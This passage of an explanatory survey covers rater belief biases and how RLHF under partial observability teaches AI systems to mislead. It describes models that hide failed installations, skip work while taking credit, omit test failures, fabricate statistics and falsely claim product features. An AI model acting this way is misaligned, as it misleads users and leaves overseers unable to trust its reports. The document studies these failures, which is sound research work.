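Augenblick and colleagues then examined betting prices for about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of stock-index options. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so they relied on the fact that the squared changes in a Bayesian's belief must, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty about the outcome. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, and this excess disappeared or reversed near the end, so having real money at stake evidently doesn't eliminate the error.

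How people update also depends on the question they are asked. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people underreacted to information when judging the underlying state but overreacted to the same information when forecasting the next outcome. By analogy, a rater reading one test report could make opposite errors when asked "Is this assistant reliable?" and "Will its next program work?" The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction in complex environments, which are closer to a rater's job than urn experiments are.

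### Which errors help a selective presenter

The table below uses the earlier example of the coding assistant that reports one pass from three tests, with the same pass rates, and adds the errors one at a time. The value c = 0.7 is the average after a single draw in Benjamin's survey, including unpaid experiments, and d = 0.6 is illustrative. Each entry is the probability that a rater assigns to the program being sound after seeing the reported pass.

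| Rater | If 60% of programs are sound | If 10% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule and updates correctly | 63% | 11% |
| Neglects selection | 73% | 17% |
| Neglects selection and under-infers | 69% | 14% |
| Neglects selection, under-infers and neglects base rates | 66% | 29% |

Selection neglect helps the presenter in both columns. Under-inference hurts the presenter but offsets less than half of the inflation. Base-rate neglect pulls every prior toward 50%, so it hurts an assistant with a good record and helps one with a bad record. In the second column, it helps the presenter more than selection neglect does.

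The regression can miss selection neglect entirely. If a researcher calculates the likelihood ratio as though the assistant had picked the test at random, the rater in the second row has c = 1 and looks Bayesian. Under the true disclosure rule, the same answers give c = 4.4, because a pass chosen from three tests is much weaker evidence than the rater thinks. To interpret c, an experimenter has to know how the evidence reached the subject.

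Misjudging the strength of evidence also favors selective reports over complete ones, even if raters know the disclosure rule. In the earlier example with good and bad systems equally likely, one pass selected from three tests should lead to a rating of 56%, and a full report of three passes to 89%. If raters judged strength as the card players did, the selective report would get 57% and the full report 82%, a loss of seven points for full disclosure. Nobody has fitted the card players' curve to raters, so the sizes of these effects are only a rough guide.

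Selective disclosure can also mislead people because they are poor at using sample size, and in Gao's model only the size of a data set can reveal that records were deleted. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked in 1972 how the share of boys would vary from day to day among 10, 100 or 1,000 births, respondents gave essentially the same distribution for all three numbers. People also have an intuition that a sample should be large relative to its population. This is a mistake for random samples from a large population, but it would help a rater here, because the share of records left out is what matters.

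Selection neglect can also get worse as the selection becomes more skilled. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others' investments. Subjects neglected selection and became too optimistic, and the bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the projects that go ahead make the rest look better. Similarly, an assistant that gets better at finding its own best evidence could mislead a naive rater more.

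Some errors make people too pessimistic instead. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) models managers who interview candidates in sequence and stop when they find a good one. The managers commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting good draws to follow bad ones. Since they see a second candidate only after a weak first one, they expect the second to be better. They therefore treat a strong second candidate as the expected reversal, but a weak one as a worrying sign about the whole labor pool. Their pessimism leads them to lower their standards and stop sooner, so the next managers learn from histories that are cut off even earlier.

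A chatbot user who asks for a new answer only after a bad one is in a similar position to the managers in He's model, and the gambler's fallacy could also lead that user to underrate the chatbot. In the model, managers without the fallacy learn the truth from the same incomplete histories, so a reminder about missing data would not address the cause.

Reminders and simpler tasks reduced neglect of selection in Enke's experiments, and repeated feedback made receivers in disclosure games more sceptical of silence. Participants who had more experience of the card task, and those who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, misjudged the strength of evidence less. The evidence that paying for accuracy helps is weaker. Under-inference was milder in experiments that paid for it, but those experiments also differed in other ways, and Enke's subjects neglected selection even with money at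 stake.

### From laboratory subjects to paid raters

Paid raters differ from these subjects in ways that could increase or reduce neglect. Enke's subjects knew the disclosure rule, had passed a quiz on it and earned more for being right. A rater comparing two chatbot answers usually doesn't know how the model chose what to mention. Often nobody can check the rater's judgment against a true answer, and the rater rarely learns whether an approved program later crashed. These differences suggest more neglect among raters than in the laboratory.

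Developers screen their raters, and some hire specialists. An experienced programmer may notice at once that a summary omits error handling, because programmers know what such a summary should contain. Raters can also sometimes run the code or look up a claim, which subjects in these experiments could not do. The laboratory results therefore make selection neglect among raters likely but are a poor guide to its size. Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic inconsistency in real RLHF labels, but inconsistency by itself doesn't show what a rater infers from an omission.

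A developer might hope to estimate the bias from the labels and subtract it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that choices alone can be insufficient. Their user repeatedly picks among several options, each of which succeeds or fails with a fixed probability, and learns from the results. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that truly succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

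ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

If μ = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.2, the option appears to work 60% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart, however long the record. Labels on chatbot answers are similarly ambiguous. A vote for the answer without a caveat may come from someone who overlooked the omission or from someone who thought the caveat useless.

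An observer can resolve the ambiguity for some biases by intervening. A user with confirmation bias, which also affects people judging AI answers, discounts an option's failures more heavily the more they trust it. Biechy and colleagues show that such a user can stay with an inferior option forever. The observer can test for this bias by making a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can fail for a fixed bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. If v = 0, for instance, the biased user perceives every forced failure correctly and reacts as an unbiased user would. The evidence for the method so far consists of proofs, simulations and trials with a small language model.

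Selection neglect looks more like a fixed bias, since Enke's neglectful subjects ignored hidden numbers whatever those numbers were likely to be. But a developer who holds the complete test log has more information than the observer in the theorem and could adapt Enke's control group. Half of the raters, chosen at random, would see the assistant's summary, and the other half would see the same summary with an entry for each omitted test. If the entries gave the actual results, the difference in labels would reflect both neglect and the information missing from the first group's summary. To isolate neglect, the developer would need to tell both groups the disclosure rule and limit each entry to what a careful rater could infer from it, as Enke did with the 70s shown to the control group.

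## What training learns when raters see only part of what happened

In an early case of partial observability, OpenAI researchers in 2017 trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that raters sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, blocking their view, because they believed the hand was holding it.

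Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled such failures mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They used the model to work out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened, and whether a developer who knew the raters' beliefs could correct the result.

### From hidden events to a rating

In the model, an AI system acts in an environment that moves through a sequence of states. If the system is installing software, for example, the states are the successive conditions of the computer. The system sees every state. Each state has a reward, and the sum of the rewards in a sequence s is its return, G(s). The return represents how good the rater would judge the sequence to be if they knew everything that happened in it.

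The rater sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file. Several different sequences can produce the same log. After reading it, the rater has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might lie behind the log. The rater then values the log at the expected return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

If a rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the sequence that produced a log was worth 10 and a 70% chance that it was worth 0, the apparent return is 3, whichever sequence occurred.

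The rater's belief can come from careful Bayesian updating or from guesswork. The main results require only that its probabilities add up to 1, so they also cover selection neglect, which here means underestimating the probability of events missing from a log.

When the rater compares two logs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of each choice, with apparent returns in place of scores.

### Why training maximizes appearances

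Standard RLHF fits the same formula but assumes that the rater saw the whole sequence. With unlimited comparisons, the share of raters choosing each option gives the exact probabilities, and inverting the formula turns these into differences in score. If raters saw everything, this would recover the true return G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. With partial observations, the same calculation recovers G_obs instead.

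The reward model can therefore predict every rater's choice perfectly and still be wrong about what happened. Training then maximizes J_obs(π), the average apparent return of the sequences that the policy π produces, but the rater wants a high J(π), their average true return. A policy does well on J_obs if the rater is likely to believe that good sequences happened, whether or not they did.

Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem, because its implicit reward is also fit to the raters' choices. The derivation assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the reward model can represent G_obs, which may not break down into separate rewards for each state.

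### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can be wrong about a sequence in two directions:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ over the sequences that a policy π produces. Lang and colleagues use these averages to compare a trained policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

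A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent return J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's, so it looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return J are both lower than the reference policy's, meaning that raters underestimate it less, but it performs worse.

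Overjustification is harmful because providing the extra information takes time or other resources away from the task itself. The paper's example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes, leaving 45 for planning. A student who spends the full hour proving how much they did gives the adviser a more accurate picture but leaves no time to plan.

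The paper borrows a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A policy can be deceptive in this sense without intending to deceive or representing anyone's beliefs.

Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by appearances but not in fact, and another that is best in fact but not by appearances. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short:

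1. A rater can't overestimate and underestimate the same sequence, so at most one of the two errors is above zero, and E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's sequences gives Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).
2. Compared with the truly best policy, the trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. The right-hand side is therefore larger for the trained policy, and so is the left-hand side.
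3. The left-hand side can be larger only if Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. A higher Ē⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A lower Ē⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

The proof doesn't depend on training having finished. It applies to any two policies where one looks better to raters but is worse, so it also covers a half-trained model. However, it does little more than sort the possible failures into two types, and it doesn't predict how often they occur or how severe they are.

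Overestimation also doesn't prove that training made a bad choice. In one of the paper's small examples, raters overrate the selected action even though it is the best one available. In another, they underrate the selected action, and training passes over a better one because it looks the same to them as a very bad one.

### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads the log. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction to the command that discards error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, and would subtract a further r if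 they knew about one.

A log that shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA has two possible explanations. Either the assistant stopped, for a return of 1, or it failed and hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let p_H be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure. The apparent return of the silent log is then

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H × (5 + r)

An openly logged failure has a return of −4. After a failed installation, hiding the error looks better if 1 − p_H × (5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

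p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding is advantageous unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. With r = 5, that threshold falls to 50%. The more the rater minds having information withheld, the less suspicion it takes to make hiding disadvantageous.

The table gives the average return of each policy in two cases, both with r = 1.

| Case | Return | Stop after the drivers | Try CUDA, log errors | Try CUDA, hide errors |
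|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | True | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| | Apparent | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | True | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| | Apparent | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try to install CUDA and log any errors. RLHF teaches it to hide them, which lowers true return by half a point but raises apparent return by a full point. Raters overestimate the return of the policy that hides errors by 1.5 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. If their suspicion rose above 83%, RLHF would select the honest policy.

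Making the rater more suspicious does not help in the second case. Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one third, so an assistant with a 10% chance should stop. But stopping leaves nothing about the installation in the log, which a very suspicious rater interprets as a probable cover-up. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will almost certainly fail and to log the failure, to show that it is hiding nothing. The assistant loses 3.5 points through this behavior, which is called overjustification.

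When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, RLHF does not learn the right policy, however suspicious the raters are. Stopping always leaves a silent log. Trying and hiding errors leaves the same silent log if the attempt fails and a visible success if it works, so it always looks better to raters than stopping.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by simulation. They fitted a reward model to the choice probabilities of a simulated rater, computed the best policy for that reward model, and varied r and the rater's suspicion. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

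A policy can even hide things it never controlled. In another of their examples, an episode starts at random in a good or a bad state, and the rater can't see which. If the bad state is bad enough, RLHF selects a route that leaves the rater unsure of the starting state instead of a more rewarding route that reveals it. If the episode started in the good state, RLHF can select a less rewarding route that reveals this.

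### Paying to show a success

In the paper's other installation example, the log omits successes instead of failures. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer reports only errors, so the log looks the same whether the assistant installed NumPy successfully or never tried. A verbose option prints a long report of success, which the rater would rather not read.

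Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a failure −1 and a verbose success 5 − r. The rater's trust, p_D, is the probability they give to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The apparent value of that log is then 5 × p_D.

Suppose that the installation works half the time and r = 1. The quiet installation has the highest true value, at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. The verbose one is worth 1.5 and stopping is worth 0. For the rater, though, stopping appears to be worth 5 × p_D, and it carries no risk of a visible error. It therefore always looks better than the quiet installation. It also looks better than the verbose one once 5 × p_D exceeds 1.5, at a trust of 30%. For a chance of success p, the general threshold is

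p_D = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5

Training therefore teaches the assistant to skip the installation and take credit for it when the rater's trust is above 30%, and to print a verbose log that nobody wants when trust is lower. No level of trust leads to the quiet installation, which the rater would choose if they could see what happened. In simulations, the assistant switched between skipping and verbose logging where the formula predicts, except in four settings.

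At 90% trust, skipping the installation shows both failures. Raters overestimate it by 4.5 points, which is deceptive inflation. They would have underestimated the quiet installation by an average of 0.25 points, because they would have failed to recognize some of its successes. Skipping avoids that small error but loses 2 points, so by the paper's definition it is also overjustification.

### If the rater knew the policy

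The distortion disappears if the rater knows which policy produced the log, knows how the environment works and updates by Bayes' rule. Then J_obs(π) = J(π) for every policy, because a Bayesian's estimates of the return, averaged over all the logs a policy produces, equal the policy's true expected return. The average belief in the disclosure models is fixed for the same reason. A rater who knew this much could work out the policy's average return without the log.

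The assistant that always hides CUDA errors succeeds half the time. A rater who knows that it hides them treats a silent log as a certain failure, with a return of −5 when r = 1. The average apparent return is then (11 − 5) / 2 = 3, which equals the true return. Logging errors still gives a return of 3.5, so the assistant no longer gains by hiding them.

Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It would require the rater's belief to change with every change in the policy, but in RLHF the reward model stores judgments of whichever version the raters saw. Suppose they judged an early version that rarely hid errors, and correctly put the chance that a silent log concealed a failure at 10%. Under that outdated belief, a later version that always hides errors would have an apparent return of 5.7, against a true return of 3. New comparisons would correct the belief only if the raters learned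 that silent logs had become more likely to conceal failures.

Raters cannot, in general, compensate by choosing their labels strategically. In another example from the paper's appendix, no consistent way of labeling makes training favor the best action. An assistant can make a careful repair, make a sloppy one or do nothing. The careful repair is the best choice, but it sometimes fails and leaves the program visibly unrepaired. When it succeeds, the result looks the same as a sloppy repair. If raters favor programs that look repaired, training selects the sloppy repair, which always looks finished, and if they favor programs that look unrepaired, training selects doing nothing.

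### Giving the reward model the rater's belief

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it treats a rating as a judgment of what happened, even though the rater was judging what they believed had happened. A developer who knew the rater's belief could correct this. If a rater approves of the robot hand because they believe it grasped the ball when it only hovered, the approval is evidence that they value grasping, so the reward model should credit grasping instead of hovering.

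The rater's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible sequence of events. Multiplying B by the list of true returns G gives the list of apparent returns. With unlimited feedback, the developer can learn B·G up to a constant, but then has to infer G from it.

Sometimes this can't be done. Suppose another set of returns differs from G by an amount G′ that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every log. Then B·(G + G′) = B·G, and raters with either set of values would give identical feedback. The set of all such differences is the kernel of B, written ker B. The developer can rule some of them out, because true returns are sums of rewards for individual states. The returns that have this form make up a set called im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that adds up the rewards. The returns G̃ that fit all the feedback are exactly those of the form

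G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant. Lang and colleagues call ker B ∩ im Γ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant, and so determines the best policy. If it contains anything else, more feedback of the same kind won't help.

The CUDA example has a dangerous ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant added the instruction to discard errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. Adding 100 to the reward for success with the instruction, and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it, then leaves every apparent return unchanged. An assistant trained on the altered rewards would always discard errors, and no comparison could show that the rater never wanted this.

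The feedback in the NumPy example leaves no ambiguity about the returns, even though a quiet success and stopping after Python produce the same log. Every other log has only one explanation, and returns are sums, so the developer can work out what stopping is worth. The return for stopping after Python equals the return for installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, minus the return for failing to install NumPy without Python, plus the return for doing nothing. If the rater has 90% trust and values the shared log at 4.5 points more than stopping, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

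Random errors in what raters see are easier to undo than omissions. In one example, two actions are worth −1 and 2, and the rater mistakes each for the other a third of the time. A Bayesian rater who knows this error rate, and starts out thinking the actions equally likely, values the two observations at 0 and 1. A developer who also knows the error rate can recover the true difference of 3. This is possible because the two actions still produce different patterns of observations. If an omission makes two events always look the same, the developer can't recover the difference in their values from ratings of those observations.

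Biechy and colleagues showed that choices alone may not reveal how a person perceives outcomes. The ambiguity here is a further obstacle, because even a developer who already knows what the rater believes may be unable to infer what the rater values.

### Four tests of the repair

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the correct belief matrix. They trained both on the choice probabilities of a simulated rater, with r = 1 throughout.

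| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about the silent log | Standard RLHF learns to | RLHF with the belief matrix learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try and log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
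| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The repair finds the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF finds it in none. The repair fails in the first row because of the ambiguity about successful CUDA installations. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, so the paper attributes the repair's success there to luck. This leaves the two NumPy cases as evidence that the repair works for the reason the theory gives.

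Using the belief matrix can do harm when the feedback still fits more than one reward function. Suppose options A and B look the same to raters and are equally good, while C looks different and is better. Standard RLHF picks C because the apparent returns happen to be correct. With the belief matrix, the feedback also fits a reward function that rates A far too high and B far too low, and training on that function would select A. A developer would need another rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit, or a way to act cautiously when they differ.

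### Small errors in the belief matrix

No developer will know a rater's beliefs exactly. The paper's robustness theorem says that if there is no ambiguity, and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by a sufficiently small amount ρ, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The double bars denote the overall size of a list or a matrix, and G̃ is the return that the developer infers by fitting the apparent returns as closely as possible. Q is a polynomial that depends on the true belief matrix. Q is large when very different values would lead to nearly the same feedback. The error shrinks to zero as ρ does, and a policy that is best for G̃ comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable return.

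The developer can tolerate less error in its estimate of the rater's trust when that trust is low. In the NumPy example, the developer infers the value of a quiet success by dividing the extra value of the ambiguous log over stopping by the rater's trust. If the trust is really 90% and the developer assumes 95%, the inferred value is 4.5 / 0.95, or about 4.7, instead of 5. A verbose success is worth 4, so the assistant still learns to install quietly. If the trust is really 10%, the ambiguous log is worth only 0.5 more than stopping. A developer who assumes 15% then infers a value of 0.5 / 0.15, or about 3.3, which is less than 4, so the assistant goes back to printing verbose reports.

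### Modeling features instead of whole histories

A belief matrix with a column for every possible sequence of events is impractical for real software, and people don't hold such beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggested instead modeling raters' expectations of the features they care about, and Lang and Forré developed the idea. In their version, an output has features, such as the simplicity of a piece of code or the presence of a security flaw, and each feature has a strength. The true return is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but uses the strengths the rater believes the features have.

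Raters can miss part of what happened even when they see the whole output, because they may misunderstand it. Suppose, for example, that raters judge four blocks of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a security flaw that they miss, and they see none in the others. Their feedback then doesn't show how much they dislike security flaws, and it is even consistent with a reward function that favors them.

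Adding a fifth block with a flaw that the raters notice solves the problem. The raters believe it differs from the block with the unnoticed flaw only in being insecure, so the difference between the two ratings is the value they place on security. The developer can then apply that value to every flawed block, including the one whose flaw the raters missed. In general, there is no ambiguity if the features of every possible output are weighted combinations of the features that raters believed they saw in the examples. Lang and Forré call a model of the raters' beliefs *complete* when it meets this condition. Raters can miss some flaws as long as they catch some of each kind.

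But the developer must know which outputs have the flaw and which flaws the raters missed. A developer with a reliable flaw detector could show its results to the raters instead. The method would be more useful if a model's internal representations contained this information in a form that developers could use for training but could not easily explain to people.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the developer know the exact features in the rater's mind. The developer can instead use a broader model that can reproduce every combination of values and feedback the true model allows. They say such a model *covers* the true one. If the broader model is also complete, the developer can infer the correct returns from it. But a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers, and often more.

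Prior knowledge can remove some of that ambiguity. In a simplified version of the robot-hand problem, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the rater looks from below and can't see how high anything is. A reward function that gives +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image produces the same ratings as one that ignores both. If the developer knows that the rater doesn't care about orientation, the developer can rule out the first function, which removes all the ambiguity in this example.

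One proposal for real systems is to build the covering model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model whose internal representations may already contain the concepts people use. Interpretability research gives this some support, since simple linear methods can extract many recognizable concepts from language models. The proposal is preliminary, and the model would have to represent both what is true and what a rater mistakenly believes after seeing a particular output.

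### Objections to the model

The installation examples each have about half a dozen states, simulated raters, and rewards that the authors chose. A real coding session can produce thousands of lines of log, and nobody has measured p_H or p_D for working raters. The thresholds of 83% and 30% illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Later experiments examine how large the inflation is in language models.

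The model also assumes a single rater with fixed values, who computes an expected return and chooses between logs according to the logistic formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do this, but argue that the assumption is optimistic and that real raters would probably cause problems at least as bad. That argument is plausible for the failure results but less reassuring for the repair, which uses the same formula to infer values from choices. Enke's subjects tended either to correct fully for missing evidence or to ignore it altogether. If raters do the same, a single belief matrix fitted to their average would describe few of them.

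By design, the model also excludes systems that tell people directly what they have done, such as assistants that write their own reports. It assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. The theorem would apply to a written summary if the summary were treated as part of the environment, but a developer would then have to know what raters infer from each of an enormous number of possible summaries.

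Developers can also reduce the need for the belief model. Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap judgments from partial observations with expensive ones from full observations, and letting raters question the system about what they can't see. Questioning helps only if the answers are true, and nobody yet has a general way to make a model accurately report the information it has.

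## How trained models come to select evidence that raters approve

Language models usually describe their own work, so they choose much of the evidence that raters see. OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 version of GPT-3, searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers, so raters could check a claim without doing their own research. Its developers warned that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources that raters found convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, also backed its answers with exact quotations. Its developers pointed out that a genuine quotation can support a false answer, such as the advertising claim that Red Bull gives you wings.

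### Why approval can favor omission

Suppose a coding assistant has written a program that passed nine tests and failed one. Its summary can mention the failure or leave it out, and both versions are true. Before RLHF, the assistant leaves the failure out of one summary in ten. If raters prefer the summary without the failure 60% of the time, the odds that they choose it are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With a penalty strength of λ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, training multiplies the odds of an omission by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The assistant then leaves the failure out of about 86% of its summaries.

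When raters check facts, training can shift from rewarding false statements to rewarding selective ones. Suppose raters give 0 points to a summary that admits a test failure and 0.5 to one that omits it. A third summary falsely says that all ten tests passed, and raters give it 1 point if they believe it and −2 if they catch the lie. If they catch it with probability q, its average score is 1 − 3q. When q is above one sixth, that average is below 0.5, so the assistant scores best by omitting the failure.

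### Raters who accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. In one task, a model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small by 2024 standards.

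For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming result therefore concerns an automated substitute for human approval, although the substitute correlated with raters' judgments almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

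Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the passage available. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Raters earned more money for accurate judgments, and the researchers didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
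|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which tasks it failed can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

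The raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes per question in both conditions. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

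Selective disclosure accounts for only part of the effect. The trained question-answering model sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage that favored a wrong answer, which were hard to catch even for raters who looked up the quotation. It also invented statistics, gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made subtler causal errors. It had fabricated evidence before RLHF too, but raters found the later fabrications more convincing. Wen and colleagues give examples of these patterns but don't measure how much selective quotation or any of the others contributed to the effect.

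The programs are more like a badly chosen sample than a false statement. After RLHF, an incorrect program could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%, but raters could find its errors more easily. A rater who tries a few simple inputs treats the results as a sample of everything the program does. Rewarding success on simple tests had made that sample unrepresentative, even though the program concealed nothing. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests.

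### A judge that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results. They found that the reward models for the questions scored each argument without access to the passage, and that the model in training received only the passage's opening, under 500 tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

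Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment.

A control run separated some of these changes by using the newer model and written reasoning without the full passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the passage explains most of the gain in accuracy. It doesn't fully explain why accuracy had slipped in the original setup while the reward rose, because that pattern also disappeared in the control run. The control run might still count as misleading by Wen and colleagues' standard, which is approval rising faster than correctness. Settling that would require human raters, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the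 human study.

They also left the other two settings untested. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this, and that judges in the earlier research it drew on had other information to help them.

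Given this critique, the question-answering experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would try to avoid training on questions that neither the model nor the judge has the information to answer. It is more useful as an example of partial observability. A judge without the passage can reward an argument only for how convincing it sounds, and giving the passage back to the judge and the model allowed accuracy to improve. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, but doubt that the experiment measures how much it happens with paid raters.

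### Claims that stopped tracking the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. It studies an AI assistant in an online shop. A buyer asks the assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The buyer sees only the prices of three products, while the assistant has a full or partial list of their features. RLHF rewarded the assistant for the buyer's immediate satisfaction, before the buyer could learn whether the product had the feature.

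The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied the information the assistant had about the feature. The table shows how often the small open model Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
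| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These are mostly failures of truthfulness rather than disclosure. The claims in the bottom row are false, and those in the middle row are unsupported, though some could happen to be true.

After RLHF, a buyer who understood the assistant's behavior would learn very little from its claim that a product had a feature. Suppose the three situations are equally common. Before RLHF, a positive claim meant a 73% chance that the assistant knew the feature was there, because 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) = 0.73. After RLHF, the same calculation gives 39%, barely more than the 33% that the buyer would assume without asking. The assistant's statements that a feature was missing remained about as reliable as before, but when the product lacked the feature, the assistant said so in only 25.8% of cases, down from 61.9%.

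Liang and colleagues summarize the change with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association between the information the assistant had and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

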